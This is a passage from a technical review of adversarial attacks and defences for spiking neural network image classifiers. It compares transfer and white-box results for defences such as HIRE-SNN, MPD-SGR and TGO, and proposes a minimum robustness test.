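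| Dataset | Training before conversion | Spiking substitute | Conventional substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 6.9% | 22.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 42.3% | 29.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 3.2% | 48.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 11.9% | 25.5% |
| SVHN | Ordinary | 15.0% | 89.2% |
| SVHN | Adversarial | 29.9% | 44.5% |

Adversarial training before conversion helps against the spiking substitute on all three datasets, but appears to do harm against the conventional substitute on CIFAR-100 and SVHN. This is probably because each target has its own conventional substitute. Examples from an ordinary conventional network barely affect the adversarially fine-tuned SNN converted from it, while examples from an adversarially trained network transfer better. An attacker with both substitutes would use the more damaging one, and the adversarially trained networks are more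 robust to that attack on every dataset.

The conventional substitute also showed that one white-box attack was weak. A variant of the CIFAR-10 network, trained with the TRADES loss before conversion, kept 62.0% accuracy under white-box PGD with the surrogate gradient used in training. Adversarial examples from its conventional substitute lowered accuracy to 38.2%, even though the attacker had no access to the SNN's weights. The full set of 19 white-box attacks lowered it to 19.7%.

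Özdenizci and Legenstein also ran the Square attack, a query-based method that tries random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that bring the target closer to an error. After 5,000 queries, their converted network was 50.2% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 18.8% on CIFAR-100, compared with 46.3% and 17.5% for SNN-RAT. These leads of 3.9 and 1.3 points are close to the leads of 3.1 and 1.6 points under white-box PGD at 8/255. Because the Square attack uses no gradients, this similarity is evidence that the advantage over SNN-RAT did not come from differences in gradient quality.

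### Four defences from 2024

Four later methods alter the neuron, the input coding or the training loss. Stochastic gating (StoG) adds a random gate to each spiking neuron. DLIF changes the neuron's dynamics so that small disturbances of the membrane potential do not build up. FEEL-SNN filters out different ranges of spatial frequency at different time steps and lets the leak vary. Sparse-gradient regularisation (SR) penalises the gradient of the output with respect to the input, so that fewer pixels strongly affect the output.

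Jiang and colleagues compare all four in one set of white-box tests, on a VGG11 trained on CIFAR-10 with 8 time steps. The table shows accuracy on clean images and under seven-step PGD at 8/255. REG is the baseline with ordinary training, and SNN-RAT is the baseline with adversarial training.

| Method | Clean, ordinary training | PGD, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | PGD, adversarial training |
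|---|---|---|---|---|
| REG or SNN-RAT | 92.5% | 0.9% | 91.4% | 23.0% |
| StoG | 91.6% | 0.3% | 90.1% | 27.7% |
| DLIF | 92.0% | 0.1% | 88.9% | 27.2% |
| FEEL-SNN | 90.1% | 6.7% | 89.0% | 29.5% |
| SR | 91.0% | 8.6% | 88.3% | 28.6% |

Without adversarial training, StoG and DLIF are no better than the baseline. With adversarial training, all four methods are 4 to 7 points ahead of SNN-RAT. The comparison doesn't include a transfer attack, so it doesn't show whether these gains would hold against an attacker who uses a substitute model. It also comes from the developers of a competing method, who may have had less reason to tune the other four.

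### Keeping neurons away from the threshold

Two more recent defences both start from the observation that a small perturbation can change whether a neuron spikes only if its potential is already close to the threshold. Neurons near the threshold also have the largest surrogate gradients, so they give a gradient attack most of its information.

MPD-SGR, the 2025 method of Jiang and colleagues, treats the potentials in each part of a layer as a bell curve. Let μ be their average distance above the threshold (negative if they are below it), σ their standard deviation, and γ the distance from the threshold at which the surrogate gradient reaches zero. The share of neurons with a usable gradient is then

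Ω = Φ((μ + γ)/σ) − Φ((μ − γ)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With γ = 1, μ = −0.5 and σ = 1, Ω is 62%. If training lowers μ to −1 and raises σ to 1.5, Ω falls to 41%. MPD-SGR adds the average of Ω, multiplied by a constant, to the training loss. A constant of about 0.05 gave the best balance between clean and attacked accuracy. With too large a constant, too little gradient remains for the network to learn from.

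MPD-SGR raised the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 VGG11 with 4 time steps under white-box PGD from 0.9% to 17.2% without adversarial training, and from 20.6% to 28.9% with it.

The transfer attack used examples from an unregularised substitute against both the baseline and the defended network. Jiang and colleagues present the results as a plot and describe the gains as comparable to those in the white-box tests, which they take as a sign that the defence does not rely on gradient masking. However, an undefended substitute may favour the defended network, so similar results from a substitute trained with MPD-SGR would strengthen their case.

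Random noise provides better evidence because it involves neither gradients nor a substitute. On CIFAR-100, uniform noise of up to 0.1 per pixel value lowered the baseline's accuracy by 23 points, from 72.8% to 49.9%, but lowered the MPD-SGR network's by only 6 points, from 70.4% to 64.2%. The MPD-SGR network is therefore less sensitive to small changes than the baseline, at least in random directions.

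*Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes threshold guarding optimisation (TGO), which combines noise with a penalty on neurons whose potential V is close to the threshold θ. The penalty for each neuron is max(0, δ − |V − θ|). If the margin δ were 0.3, a neuron 0.1 from the threshold would add 0.2 to the penalty, and one 0.4 away would add nothing. The penalty's weight starts at zero and grows during training, because a large weight early on stopped the networks from converging. TGO reduced the number of neurons near the threshold by about 40%.

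Some neurons stay near the threshold because the network needs them there, so TGO adds Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.4 to their potential. Without noise, a neuron at 0.98 with a threshold of 1 does not fire, and a perturbation of 0.04 makes it fire every time. With noise, the same perturbation raises its chance of firing from 48.7% to only 51.3%. The perturbation has less effect on the neuron's average output, but whether the neuron fires is now close to random.

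TGO has no published transfer results because its experiments cover only attacks on the defended network itself. On a CIFAR-10 WideResNet-16, seven-step white-box PGD reduced accuracy to 0% for the vanilla SNN and 11.67% for the TGO network. With 40 steps, the TGO network's accuracy fell to 0.45%. Adding TGO to SNN-RAT helped more under 40 steps, raising accuracy from 14.18% to 33.13%.

The noise makes these figures harder to interpret. It changes the attacker's gradient from run to run, so the attack should average the gradient over many runs. The experiments with averaging used only three runs per step. There, on CIFAR-100 with adversarial training, TGO was 4.5 points ahead of SR under Auto-PGD with 7 steps, but only 0.3 points ahead with 40.

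### The results side by side

Each pair of numbers in this table gives the accuracy of the baseline, then of the defended network. For robust conversion, the baseline is the SNN that had ordinary training before conversion. The white-box figures use PGD at the budget in the row, or at 8/255 for the Square attack.

| Defence and network | Substitute | Black-box attack | Clean | Black-box | White-box |
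|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIRE-SNN, VGG5, CIFAR-10 | Same training, another seed | PGD, 8/255 | 87.9 → 87.5 | 6.7 → 14.9 | 5.3 → 9.1 |
| HIRE-SNN, ResNet12, CIFAR-10 | Same training, another seed | PGD, 8/255 | 91.9 → 90.3 | 0.6 → 7.8 | 0.2 → 3.8 |
| HIRE-SNN, VGG11, CIFAR-100 | Same training, another seed | PGD, 8/255 | 65.6 → 65.1 | 6.2 → 16.1 | 2.9 → 7.5 |
| HIRE-SNN, ResNet12, CIFAR-100 | Same training, another seed | PGD, 8/255 | 61.9 → 58.9 | 2.0 → 12.1 | 0.6 → 5.3 |
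| Robust conversion, VGG11, CIFAR-10 | SNN fine-tuned from another seed | PGD, 2/255 | 93.5 → 92.1 | 76.9 → 85.4 | 59.2 → 70.0 |
| Robust conversion, VGG11, CIFAR-10 | SNN fine-tuned from another seed | PGD, 8/255 | 93.5 → 92.1 | 6.9 → 42.3 | 0.7 → 13.2 |
| Robust conversion, VGG11, CIFAR-10 | Conventional network before conversion | PGD, 8/255 | 93.5 → 92.1 | 22.0 → 29.8 | 0.7 → 13.2 |
| SNN-RAT, VGG11, CIFAR-10 | None | Square, 5,000 queries | 90.7 (defended) | 46.3 (defended) | 10.1 (defended) |
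| MPD-SGR, VGG11, CIFAR-10 | Undefended SNN, same architecture | Several, plotted | 92.5 → 90.6 | Plotted | 0.9 → 17.2 |
| TGO, WideResNet-16, CIFAR-10 | None | None reported | 93.3 → 88.8 | None reported | 0.0 → 11.7 |

The white-box figures, like the black-box ones, can't be compared between papers. Those for robust conversion and SNN-RAT come from the 19-version attack with 20 steps, while those for HIRE-SNN, MPD-SGR and TGO come from seven-step attacks. The 17.2% for MPD-SGR and the 13.2% for robust conversion therefore don't show which network is more robust.

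### What do the gains have in common?

All these defences are designed to make the output less sensitive to small changes in the input. Jiang and colleagues express this sensitivity as a product of weights, leak factors and surrogate gradients. Suppose a path from a pixel to the output passes through three layers with no leak, each with a weight of 0.8 and a surrogate gradient of 0.5. The slope along the path is (0.8 × 0.5)³, or 0.064. Halving either the weights or the surrogate gradients reduces it eightfold, to 0.008. SNN-RAT acts on the weights, FEEL-SNN partly on the leak, and MPD-SGR and TGO on the surrogate gradients. SR penalises the slope as a whole.

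A smaller slope does not always make a network safer. Moving neurons away from the threshold helps by making their spikes harder to change, but it also moves some of them outside the range where the surrogate gradient is above zero. A neuron 1.2 below the threshold has a gradient of zero with the triangular surrogate gradient that Jiang and colleagues use (γ = 1). If the attacker doubles γ, the gradient becomes 0.2. White-box tests with wider surrogate gradients could show how much of the gain depends on the attacker's choice of surrogate, and later re-tests of some defences do this.

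Jiang and colleagues trained and tested networks with three other surrogate functions. MPD-SGR raised accuracy under PGD by 5 to 18 points in all six comparisons. This shows that the method works with different training choices, but the experiment is not the same as attacking one trained network with many surrogate functions.

Defences that change only the neurons or the loss tend to do poorly under long attacks unless the network also has adversarial training. TGO's fall from 11.67% to 0.45% is the clearest example. An ablation on CIFAR-100 tested TGO's two parts, a penalty and noise, separately on a VGG-11. The penalty alone raised FGSM accuracy from 5.9% to 17.1%, but accuracy under 40-step PGD reached only 0.5%. Adding the penalty without the noise to SNN-RAT lowered accuracy under the 40-step attack from 6.9% to 6.2%.

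Gains can also look larger under transfer than under white-box attack. For HIRE-SNN at 8/255, the PGD gain under transfer was about twice the white-box gain on all four networks. On the CIFAR-10 VGG5, for example, it was 8.2 points compared with 3.8. A white-box attack at this budget leaves both the defended and baseline networks with accuracy close to zero, so the gain can only be small. A transfer attack is weaker, so there are more images that the defence can keep correctly classified.

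### How much clean accuracy do they cost?

HIRE-SNN lowered clean accuracy by between 0.4 points, on the two VGG networks, and 3.0 points, on the CIFAR-100 ResNet12. Özdenizci and Legenstein compared their method, robust conversion, with a true vanilla SNN on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with small images. Robust conversion lowered clean accuracy from 57.3% to 56.0%, while SNN-RAT lowered it to 52.8%. Under white-box PGD at 4/255, accuracy was 0.1% for the vanilla network, 17.8% for robust conversion and 16.6% for SNN-RAT.

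MPD-SGR lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points on the CIFAR-10 VGG11 with 4 time steps and by 3.1 points on an ImageNet VGG16 with direct coding. With 8 time steps on CIFAR-10, the drop could be either 0.9 or 1.8 points, because Jiang and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 91.63% in their main results but 90.69% in their appendix. Both figures appear to be for the same network, since the accuracies under attack are identical.

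TGO lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 points on the CIFAR-10 WideResNet-16. In the CIFAR-100 ablation, the penalty alone lowered it by 7.2 points and the noise alone by 0.8. With both, the drop was 4.6 points, so the noise seems to offset part of the penalty's harm. On event-camera data, adding TGO to adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 72.2% to 74.1%.

A defence prevents more errors than it causes only when the share of attacked inputs is above a break-even point, which also varies widely. For HIRE-SNN under transferred PGD, the break-even point is about 5% on the CIFAR-10 VGG5 and 23% on the CIFAR-100 ResNet12. For TGO on the WideResNet-16 under white-box PGD, it is 28% with seven attack steps and 91% with 40. Testing with too few steps can therefore make a defence appear worthwhile.

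### Does the advantage grow with ε?

HIRE-SNN has transfer results only at ε = 8/255, and it varies ε only in a white-box test of one defended network. Robust conversion has transfer results at 2/255 and 8/255, and white-box results at 4/255 as well. The next table shows by how many percentage points SNNs with adversarial training before conversion lead those with ordinary training. The transfer attack uses the spiking substitute.

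| Dataset and attack | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, white-box | −1.4 | +10.8 | +24.2 | +12.4 |
| CIFAR-10, transfer | −1.4 | +8.5 | – | +35.4 |
| CIFAR-100, white-box | −0.9 | +9.2 | +13.5 | +6.2 |
| CIFAR-100, transfer | −0.9 | +8.9 | – | +8.7 |
| SVHN, white-box | −2.3 | −2.5 | +4.6 | +11.2 |
| SVHN, transfer | −2.3 | −0.7 | – | +15.0 |

As perturbations get larger, a defended network's accuracy lead over the vanilla baseline usually grows and then shrinks. The lead starts slightly below zero because the defence lowers clean accuracy, and it grows as the baseline begins to fail while the defended network stays accurate. It shrinks once the baseline has little accuracy left to lose and the defended network starts failing too. Özdenizci and Legenstein report that beyond 16/255, their white-box attacks left every network below 1% accuracy, so no meaningful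 lead remained.

On CIFAR-10, the white-box lead is largest at 4/255 among the budgets tested, while the transfer lead is much larger at 8/255 than at 2/255. This fits with transfer being the weaker attack and needing a larger budget to do the same damage. The transfer lead would probably shrink at budgets above 8/255, but no transfer results have been published for them. On CIFAR-100, the transfer leads at 2/255 and 8/255 are almost equal. There is no measurement at 4/255, so it isn't clear whether the lead was steady or peaked in between.

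How the defence compares with the baseline depends on whether accuracy is compared by difference or by ratio. On CIFAR-10 under white-box attack, the adversarially trained network is 1.2 times as accurate as the baseline at 2/255, 2.1 times at 4/255 and 18 times at 8/255. The ratio keeps growing even as the lead in percentage points halves, because the baseline's accuracy is approaching zero. At 8/255, the adversarially trained network is 13.2% accurate and the baseline 0.7%, so both misclassify most images.

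## Does surviving a transfer attack show that a network is robust?

Surviving a transfer attack does not by itself show that a network is robust. A network is robust at an image if it gives the right answer for every altered version within the budget ε. When ε is 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image can take up to 17 levels. That allows about 10^3,780 altered versions, and a transfer attack usually tries one of them per substitute. Accuracy under the attack is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. The bound can be much too high if the substitute is a poor match for the network.

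Transfer tests can make a network look much more robust than it is. In Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, examples made with substitute models fooled the undefended SEW ResNet on at most 15.3% of images, while examples computed with its own gradients, at the same budget, fooled it on 92.0%.

Two networks can also have many adversarial examples in common even when few transfer between them. In the same tests, the SEW ResNet misclassified only 8.1% of the adversarial examples made against a large vision transformer, and the transformer misclassified 4.8% of those made against the SEW ResNet. Xu and colleagues then attacked both networks at once with a method they call mixed dynamic spiking estimation (MDSE). At each step, MDSE tries several surrogate gradients on the spiking network and keeps the one that raises the loss most. It adds the two networks' gradients together, with weights that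 it adjusts for every pixel as the attack proceeds. MDSE found a single perturbation within 0.031 that fooled both networks for 96.8% of images, compared with 12.5% for the best attack using one network's gradients. An attack on one network can miss these shared examples because it doesn't search for perturbations that also fool the other.

MDSE needs the weights of both networks, so the 96.8% isn't a black-box result. An attacker could run MDSE on several substitutes and send the resulting examples to a separate target. Those examples might transfer better than ones made from a single substitute, but these experiments don't test that.

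### What transfer tests are good for

For owners who care mainly about attackers who can't obtain the weights, accuracy under transfer attack is more relevant than white-box accuracy. But the result applies only to attackers whose substitute models are like those in the test, and a real attacker can keep trying new ones for as long as the device is in use.

Transfer tests are also an easy way to check whether a white-box attack is working. A white-box attacker could in principle find any perturbation within the budget, including every one that a substitute produces. A well-run white-box attack should therefore succeed at least as often as any transfer attack on the same images. If it doesn't, it has missed perturbations that the transfer attack found, and the measured white-box accuracy is too high. Özdenizci and Legenstein's transfer attack from a conventional substitute showed that a white-box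 accuracy of 62.0% was at least 24 points too high.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, include this comparison among five warning signs of gradient masking:

1. A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
2. A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
3. A larger budget does not make the attack stronger.
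4. An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails to reach 100% success.
5. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.

In each case, the attack that did worse had access to everything the other one used, or to a larger set of perturbations. For images, the fourth sign can be checked at ε = 0.5, where an attacker can make all the images identical by turning every pixel the same mid-grey. The network must then give every image the same label, so its worst-case accuracy on ten equally common classes is at most 10%. An attack that leaves accuracy well above that has a fault.

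Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give broader advice in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, including checking that the attack has converged, meaning that more iterations no longer improve it.

Jiang and colleagues checked their defence, MPD-SGR, for the warning signs and report that it passes the tests involving single-step attacks, larger budgets and random sampling, whether the attacker computes gradients through every time step or only through average firing rates. Passing is useful evidence, but it is less conclusive than failing. An iterative attack can outperform a single-step one even when both are weak, and two ways of computing the gradient can both miss adversarial examples that a third would find.

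Another check is to examine the gradients. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) reports that undefended SEW ResNets resisted attack about as well as several published defences, while ordinary spiking ResNets did not. It attributes the difference to sparse input gradients, which are close to zero for most pixels, and measures the size of the gradients to rule out masking. But an SNN's input gradient already depends on the surrogate gradient, so a sparse one may mean either that few pixels matter or that the surrogate lets little through. A normal overall size would not show which. An attack that works without the suspect gradient gives better evidence for either explanation.

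### The odd diagonal in the CIFAR-10 matrix

Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results form a matrix, with a row for each network used to generate adversarial examples and a column for each network attacked with them. The diagonal entries are white-box results because both networks are the same. The table compares each network's white-box result with the result from the most damaging of the other eleven sources. Each rate is the highest of four attacks at ε = 0.031.

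| Network | Own examples | Most damaging substitute | Its success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEW ResNet, directly trained | 92.0% | Directly trained spiking VGG-16 | 15.3% |
| Spiking VGG-16, directly trained | 89.9% | Conventional ResNet | 67.2% |
| Spiking VGG-16, converted, 5 steps | 60.1% | Conventional VGG-16 | 98.1% |
| Spiking VGG-16, converted, 10 steps | 57.6% | Conventional VGG-16 | 98.6% |
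| Spiking ResNet, converted, 5 steps | 48.7% | Conventional ResNet | 98.3% |
| Spiking ResNet, converted, 10 steps | 68.4% | Conventional ResNet | 99.1% |
| Conventional VGG-16 | 83.9% | Conventional ResNet | 82.2% |
| Conventional ResNet | 98.3% | Conventional VGG-16 | 83.1% |

All four converted networks show the second warning sign. Attacks that use the 10-step VGG-16's own gradients leave it with 42.4% accuracy, but adversarial examples from the conventional VGG-16 leave it with 1.4%. Checking only for the first warning sign would have missed this problem, because FGSM fooled the network on 51.2% of images and at least one iterative attack fooled it on more, as expected.

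Adversarial examples generated from the conventional VGG-16 caused it to misclassify only 83.9% of images, which is low for an undefended network at this attack budget. Surrogate gradients can't be the cause, because the VGG-16's gradients are exact. For an SNN, gradient masking is the obvious possible explanation, since a surrogate gradient can easily misdirect an attack.

The results for the two converted VGGs are even stranger, because each network was fooled more often by examples made on the other than by examples made on itself. Examples from the 5-step version fooled the 10-step version on 96.8% of images but the 5-step version itself on only 60.1%. Examples from the 10-step version fooled the 5-step version on 98.0% of images and the 10-step version itself on 57.6%. If the gradients had been uninformative, the examples should have failed on both networks.

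A later experiment in the same paper gives a stronger reason to distrust the diagonal. Xu and colleagues paired the conventional VGG-16 with the 10-step spiking one, ran Auto-PGD for 40 steps on only one of the two networks, and counted the images that both misclassified. With the better choice of source network, this was 90.7% of images. The attack therefore fooled the source network itself on at least 90.7% of images, which is higher than both diagonal entries. At least one of those entries is therefore well below what an ordinary attack can achieve.

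The surrogate-gradient experiments also support this, since white-box Auto-PGD with the arctangent succeeded on 94.1% of images against a converted VGG-16. Weak or mismatched settings for the diagonal runs now look more likely than masking as the main explanation. There may still be some masking, because the conventional substitute's 98.6% is 4.5 points above even the better white-box result. The choice of 1,000 images can't explain a gap that large, but the two experiments may have used different numbers of time steps.

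Either way, the white-box figure was wrong, and the transfer test exposed the error. This check is less useful for SEW ResNet, whose transfer rate of 15.3% is below almost any white-box result. A rate that low would have revealed a fault in the white-box attack only if that attack had failed almost completely.

### Re-tests of defended networks

Xu and colleagues also trained SNNs with four defences and attacked each with 40 steps of white-box Auto-PGD at ε = 0.031, changing only the surrogate gradient. One was HIRE-SNN. Another, borrowed from conventional networks, trains on millions of extra images generated by a diffusion model and penalises differences between the network's outputs for clean and adversarial images. The third, friendly adversarial training, stops the attack soon after it fools the network, so training uses milder examples. The fourth, temporal information concentration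 (TIC), adds a loss term that controls how much information the network carries at each time step.

The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for the least and most effective surrogate gradients. The last two columns show the success rates converted to accuracy on all test images.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Success, worst surrogate | Success, best surrogate | Accuracy, worst surrogate | Accuracy, best surrogate |
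|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIRE-SNN | 89.0% | 31.3% | 98.5% | 61% | 1% |
| Diffusion-aided training | 66.8% | 34.1% | 56.0% | 44% | 29% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 73.2% | 54.6% | 73.2% | 33% | 20% |
| TIC | 92.3% | 99.7% | 100% | 0.3% | 0% |

HIRE-SNN is the best defence in the table by 17 points when the attack uses the worst surrogate gradient, but with the best surrogate gradient it classifies only about one image in a hundred correctly and falls far behind diffusion-aided training. A poor attack can therefore rank defences in the wrong order as well as make them all look more robust than they are.

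The surrogate gradient used in training does not always give the strongest attack. On CIFAR-10, the gradient from HIRE-SNN's own training method was the most effective, with a success rate of 98.5%. On CIFAR-100, it succeeded only 68.0% of the time, while the piecewise-linear function reached 95.9%. A tester who used only the training gradient on CIFAR-100 would have counted about eight times as many surviving images as the piecewise-linear function left.

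The attack's search method also matters. Against the network with friendly adversarial training, attacks using the arctangent surrogate gradient succeeded 47.9% of the time with PGD and 73.0% with Auto-PGD, both with 40 steps. Both attacks used the same surrogate gradient, so the 25-point difference came from how they used it.

The re-test used different networks from the original papers. It tested HIRE-SNN on a VGG-16, whereas the published CIFAR-10 figures come from a VGG5 and a ResNet12. The 98.5% result doesn't refute the published transfer gain, which was real for that substitute and attack, but it leaves little reason to think that HIRE-SNN makes adversarial examples rare.

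### An attack that adapts to each neuron

Wang and colleagues (CVPR 2026) argue that testing with even standard Auto-PGD overstates the robustness of adversarially trained SNNs. They replace both parts of the attack, the surrogate gradient and the search.

Their adaptive sharpness surrogate gradient (ASSG) uses an arctangent function whose sharpness α differs from neuron to neuron:

g(d) = α / (2·[1 + (π·α·d/2)²])

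As before, d is the membrane potential minus the threshold. A larger α makes the function sharper, so less of the gradient reaches neurons far from the threshold. Wang and colleagues measure this loss with the share of the function's area that lies closer to the threshold than the neuron does:

G(d) = (2/π)·arctan(π·α·|d|/2)

If G is close to 1, hardly any of the function reaches the neuron, and its gradient has all but vanished. ASSG sets a ceiling A on the average of G and chooses the sharpest function that respects it:

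α = 2·tan(π·A/2) / (π·E|d|)

E|d| is the neuron's average distance from the threshold during the attack. The formula works because G rises more slowly as the distance grows, so the average of G cannot exceed the value of G at the average distance. The formula sets that value to A.

With A = 0.87, a value from their experiments, α is 3.07 divided by the average distance from the threshold. A neuron that stays about 0.1 from the threshold gets an α of 30.7, and one that stays about 1 away gets 3.07. No single value would suit both. If both used 30.7, G for the distant neuron would be 0.99, so that neuron would contribute almost nothing. If both used 3.07, G for the near neuron would be 0.29, and its function would be much wider than necessary.

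The average distance isn't known in advance, so the attack keeps a running estimate for each neuron, at each time step, for each image. The estimate starts at 1, and each iteration adds 10% of the new distance to 90% of the old estimate. For a neuron that is always 0.2 from the threshold, the estimate falls to 0.92 after one iteration and 0.30 after twenty, while α rises from 3.3 to about 10. This example leaves out a term that lowers α when the distance fluctuates. The early iterations therefore use flatter functions than the later ones, which may explain why some other methods raised the loss faster at first and ASSG overtook them later.

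The second part, stable adaptive projected gradient descent (SA-PGD), changes how far each pixel moves. PGD moves every pixel by a full step, even if its slope changes sign at each iteration. SA-PGD keeps two running sums:

m(i) = 0.5·m(i−1) + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

v(i) = 0.8·v(i−1) + (∇L)² / ‖(∇L)²‖₁

x(i+1) = P(x(i) + clip(η·m(i)/√v(i), −η, η))

Slopes of opposite sign cancel in m but not in v, because v uses their squares, which are always positive. Suppose two pixels have slopes of the same constant size, one always positive and the other alternating in sign. Before clipping, the first pixel moves three times as far per step as the second. Clipping limits each pixel's movement to η per iteration, and η shrinks over the run as it does in Auto-PGD.

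Wang and colleagues tested this on a SEW ResNet-19 with 4 time steps, using attacks with 100 iterations and a perturbation budget of 8/255. They trained every network on PGD examples with the same budget. The table shows the attacks' success rates on CIFAR-10. The "standard gradient" is the one used in training.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Standard gradient, Auto-PGD | ASSG, Auto-PGD | ASSG, SA-PGD |
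|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 78.7% | 75.4% | 84.1% | 88.4% |
| With SNN-RAT's weight penalty | 80.0% | 70.8% | 81.5% | 86.4% |
| With sparse-gradient regularisation | 77.9% | 60.8% | 73.8% | 77.0% |
| TRADES | 81.1% | 66.3% | 75.9% | 79.6% |

Most of the increase in attack success comes from the improved gradient. For plain adversarial training, ASSG adds 8.7 points and SA-PGD another 4.4. SA-PGD does not help with the standard gradient, where success falls from 75.4% to 75.1%, because a better search needs a useful gradient.

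The comparison favours ASSG a little, because Wang and colleagues report its results at the best value of A for each network but run rival methods such as PDSG with their published settings. This matters for ranking the attacks, but it doesn't weaken the evidence against the defences, because an attacker may choose whichever setting works best and each success is a real error by the network.

Even 88.4% is a lower limit on the best attack's success rate. With ASSG, the success rate was still rising slowly after 1,000 iterations, and changing the term for fluctuating distances raised it to 89.3%. Earlier SNN evaluations often stopped at 10 iterations or fewer.

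The overestimate of robustness can be much larger for networks with unusual neurons. Wang and colleagues adversarially trained a network of parallel spiking neurons, which have no reset and learn a separate threshold for each time step. Auto-PGD with HART, a method derived for ordinary spiking neurons, fooled the network on 44.7% of images, while ASSG with SA-PGD fooled it on 98.6%. If they had tested only with HART, this network would have looked like the most robust in the experiment.

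With Poisson coding, HART outperformed ASSG and had the highest success rate, 63.6%, against a network whose clean accuracy was 71.8%. The attack averaged over ten random encodings of the image to compute each gradient, but it ran for only 50 iterations instead of 100. The random spikes may make the network more robust, or the attack might have succeeded more often with more iterations.

### Does a stronger attack change the ranking?

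On CIFAR-10, the four defences rank the same under the standard attack and the strongest one. Sparse-gradient regularisation is the hardest to fool, followed by TRADES, SNN-RAT's penalty and plain adversarial training. Under the strongest attack, however, all four look weaker and their accuracies are closer together. If the success rates count only images that the network first classified correctly, accuracy falls from 30.5% to 17.9% with sparse-gradient regularisation and from 19.4% to 9.1% with plain adversarial training, so the gap between them shrinks from 11 points to 9.

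The order changes on the other two datasets. On CIFAR-100, SNN-RAT's penalty goes from less than a point ahead of TRADES to less than a point behind it. On CIFAR10-DVS, sparse-gradient regularisation has the highest attack success rate of the four under the standard attack, at 36.3%, but the second lowest under the strongest attack, at 43.6%. A published ranking based on a weak attack may well hold under a stronger one, but it can also fail badly, as the re-test of HIRE-SNN shows.

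Wang and colleagues left out vanilla networks because Auto-PGD with many iterations often fools them on every image, even with basic gradients. Once the baseline's accuracy is zero, a stronger attack can lower only the defended network's accuracy. If the baseline were at zero on CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training would lead it by 19 points under the standard attack and by 9 under the strongest, so the strongest attack would remove about half of the apparent benefit.

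Transfer attacks usually avoid this problem because the baseline keeps some accuracy under them, but using an undefended substitute can bias the comparison in the defence's favour.

Weak attacks can also make a defence look worse than it is. If an attack barely works on the baseline, the defence has little room to show an improvement, and its only visible effect may be a loss of clean accuracy. The undefended SEW ResNets in *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* seemed as robust as published defences, but Xu and colleagues' attack fooled an undefended SEW ResNet on 92% of images. The two used different settings, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Still, when an undefended network appears robust, researchers should check whether the attack was too weak before concluding that the network is robust.

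### A minimum test

A comparison between a defended SNN and its vanilla baseline should include at least the following steps, using the same images and budgets for both networks.

1. Describe the attacker, including whether they know the architecture, have the training data or could obtain a network that shares weights with the target. For a converted SNN, always include the conventional network it came from as a substitute.
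2. Build a pool of substitutes that contains a conventional network, an undefended SNN and an SNN with the defence, each from more than one seed. Before sending anything, check that the attack fools the undefended substitutes on nearly every image at 8/255. If it doesn't, repair the attack.
3. Craft examples on every substitute with both MIM and Auto-PGD. Send all of them to both targets, and count an image as correct only if the target classifies every version correctly.
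4. Attack both targets white-box with at least 100 iterations of Auto-PGD or SA-PGD. Use the arctangent, the surrogate gradient from training and ASSG, and again count an image as correct only if it survives every attack. Repeat with several times as many iterations on a sample of images, to see whether success is still rising.
5. Compare the transfer and white-box results image by image. Any image on which transfer succeeds and the white-box attack fails marks a failure of the white-box attack. A handful is normal. If there are many, the white-box accuracy is not usable on its own.
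6. Run one attack that needs no gradients, such as the Square attack, and test random noise of the same size.
7. Raise the budget until the white-box attack brings accuracy down to chance. On CIFAR-10, this must be possible by ε = 0.5.
8. If the network uses Poisson coding or noisy neurons, average each gradient over at least ten runs, and increase the number until the success rate stops changing.
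9. Report clean accuracy, the accuracy under each attack and the combined accuracy over all of them, for the baseline as well as the defended network.

The combined accuracy is still only an upper bound, but it is the lowest one the test can support. The transfer accuracy from step 3 should be reported alongside it, because it applies to an attacker who never gets the weights. If a defence improves the transfer accuracy but not the combined accuracy, it depends on the weights staying secret and on attackers having no better substitute than those in the pool.

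Computing time is a weak reason to leave out the white-box part of an evaluation. On one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, Wang and colleagues ran 100 iterations of SA-PGD on 256 CIFAR-10 images in 15.4 seconds with ASSG and 11.3 seconds with the standard gradient. At the ASSG speed, attacking the full test set of 10,000 images would take about ten minutes with 100 iterations and less than two hours with 1,000.
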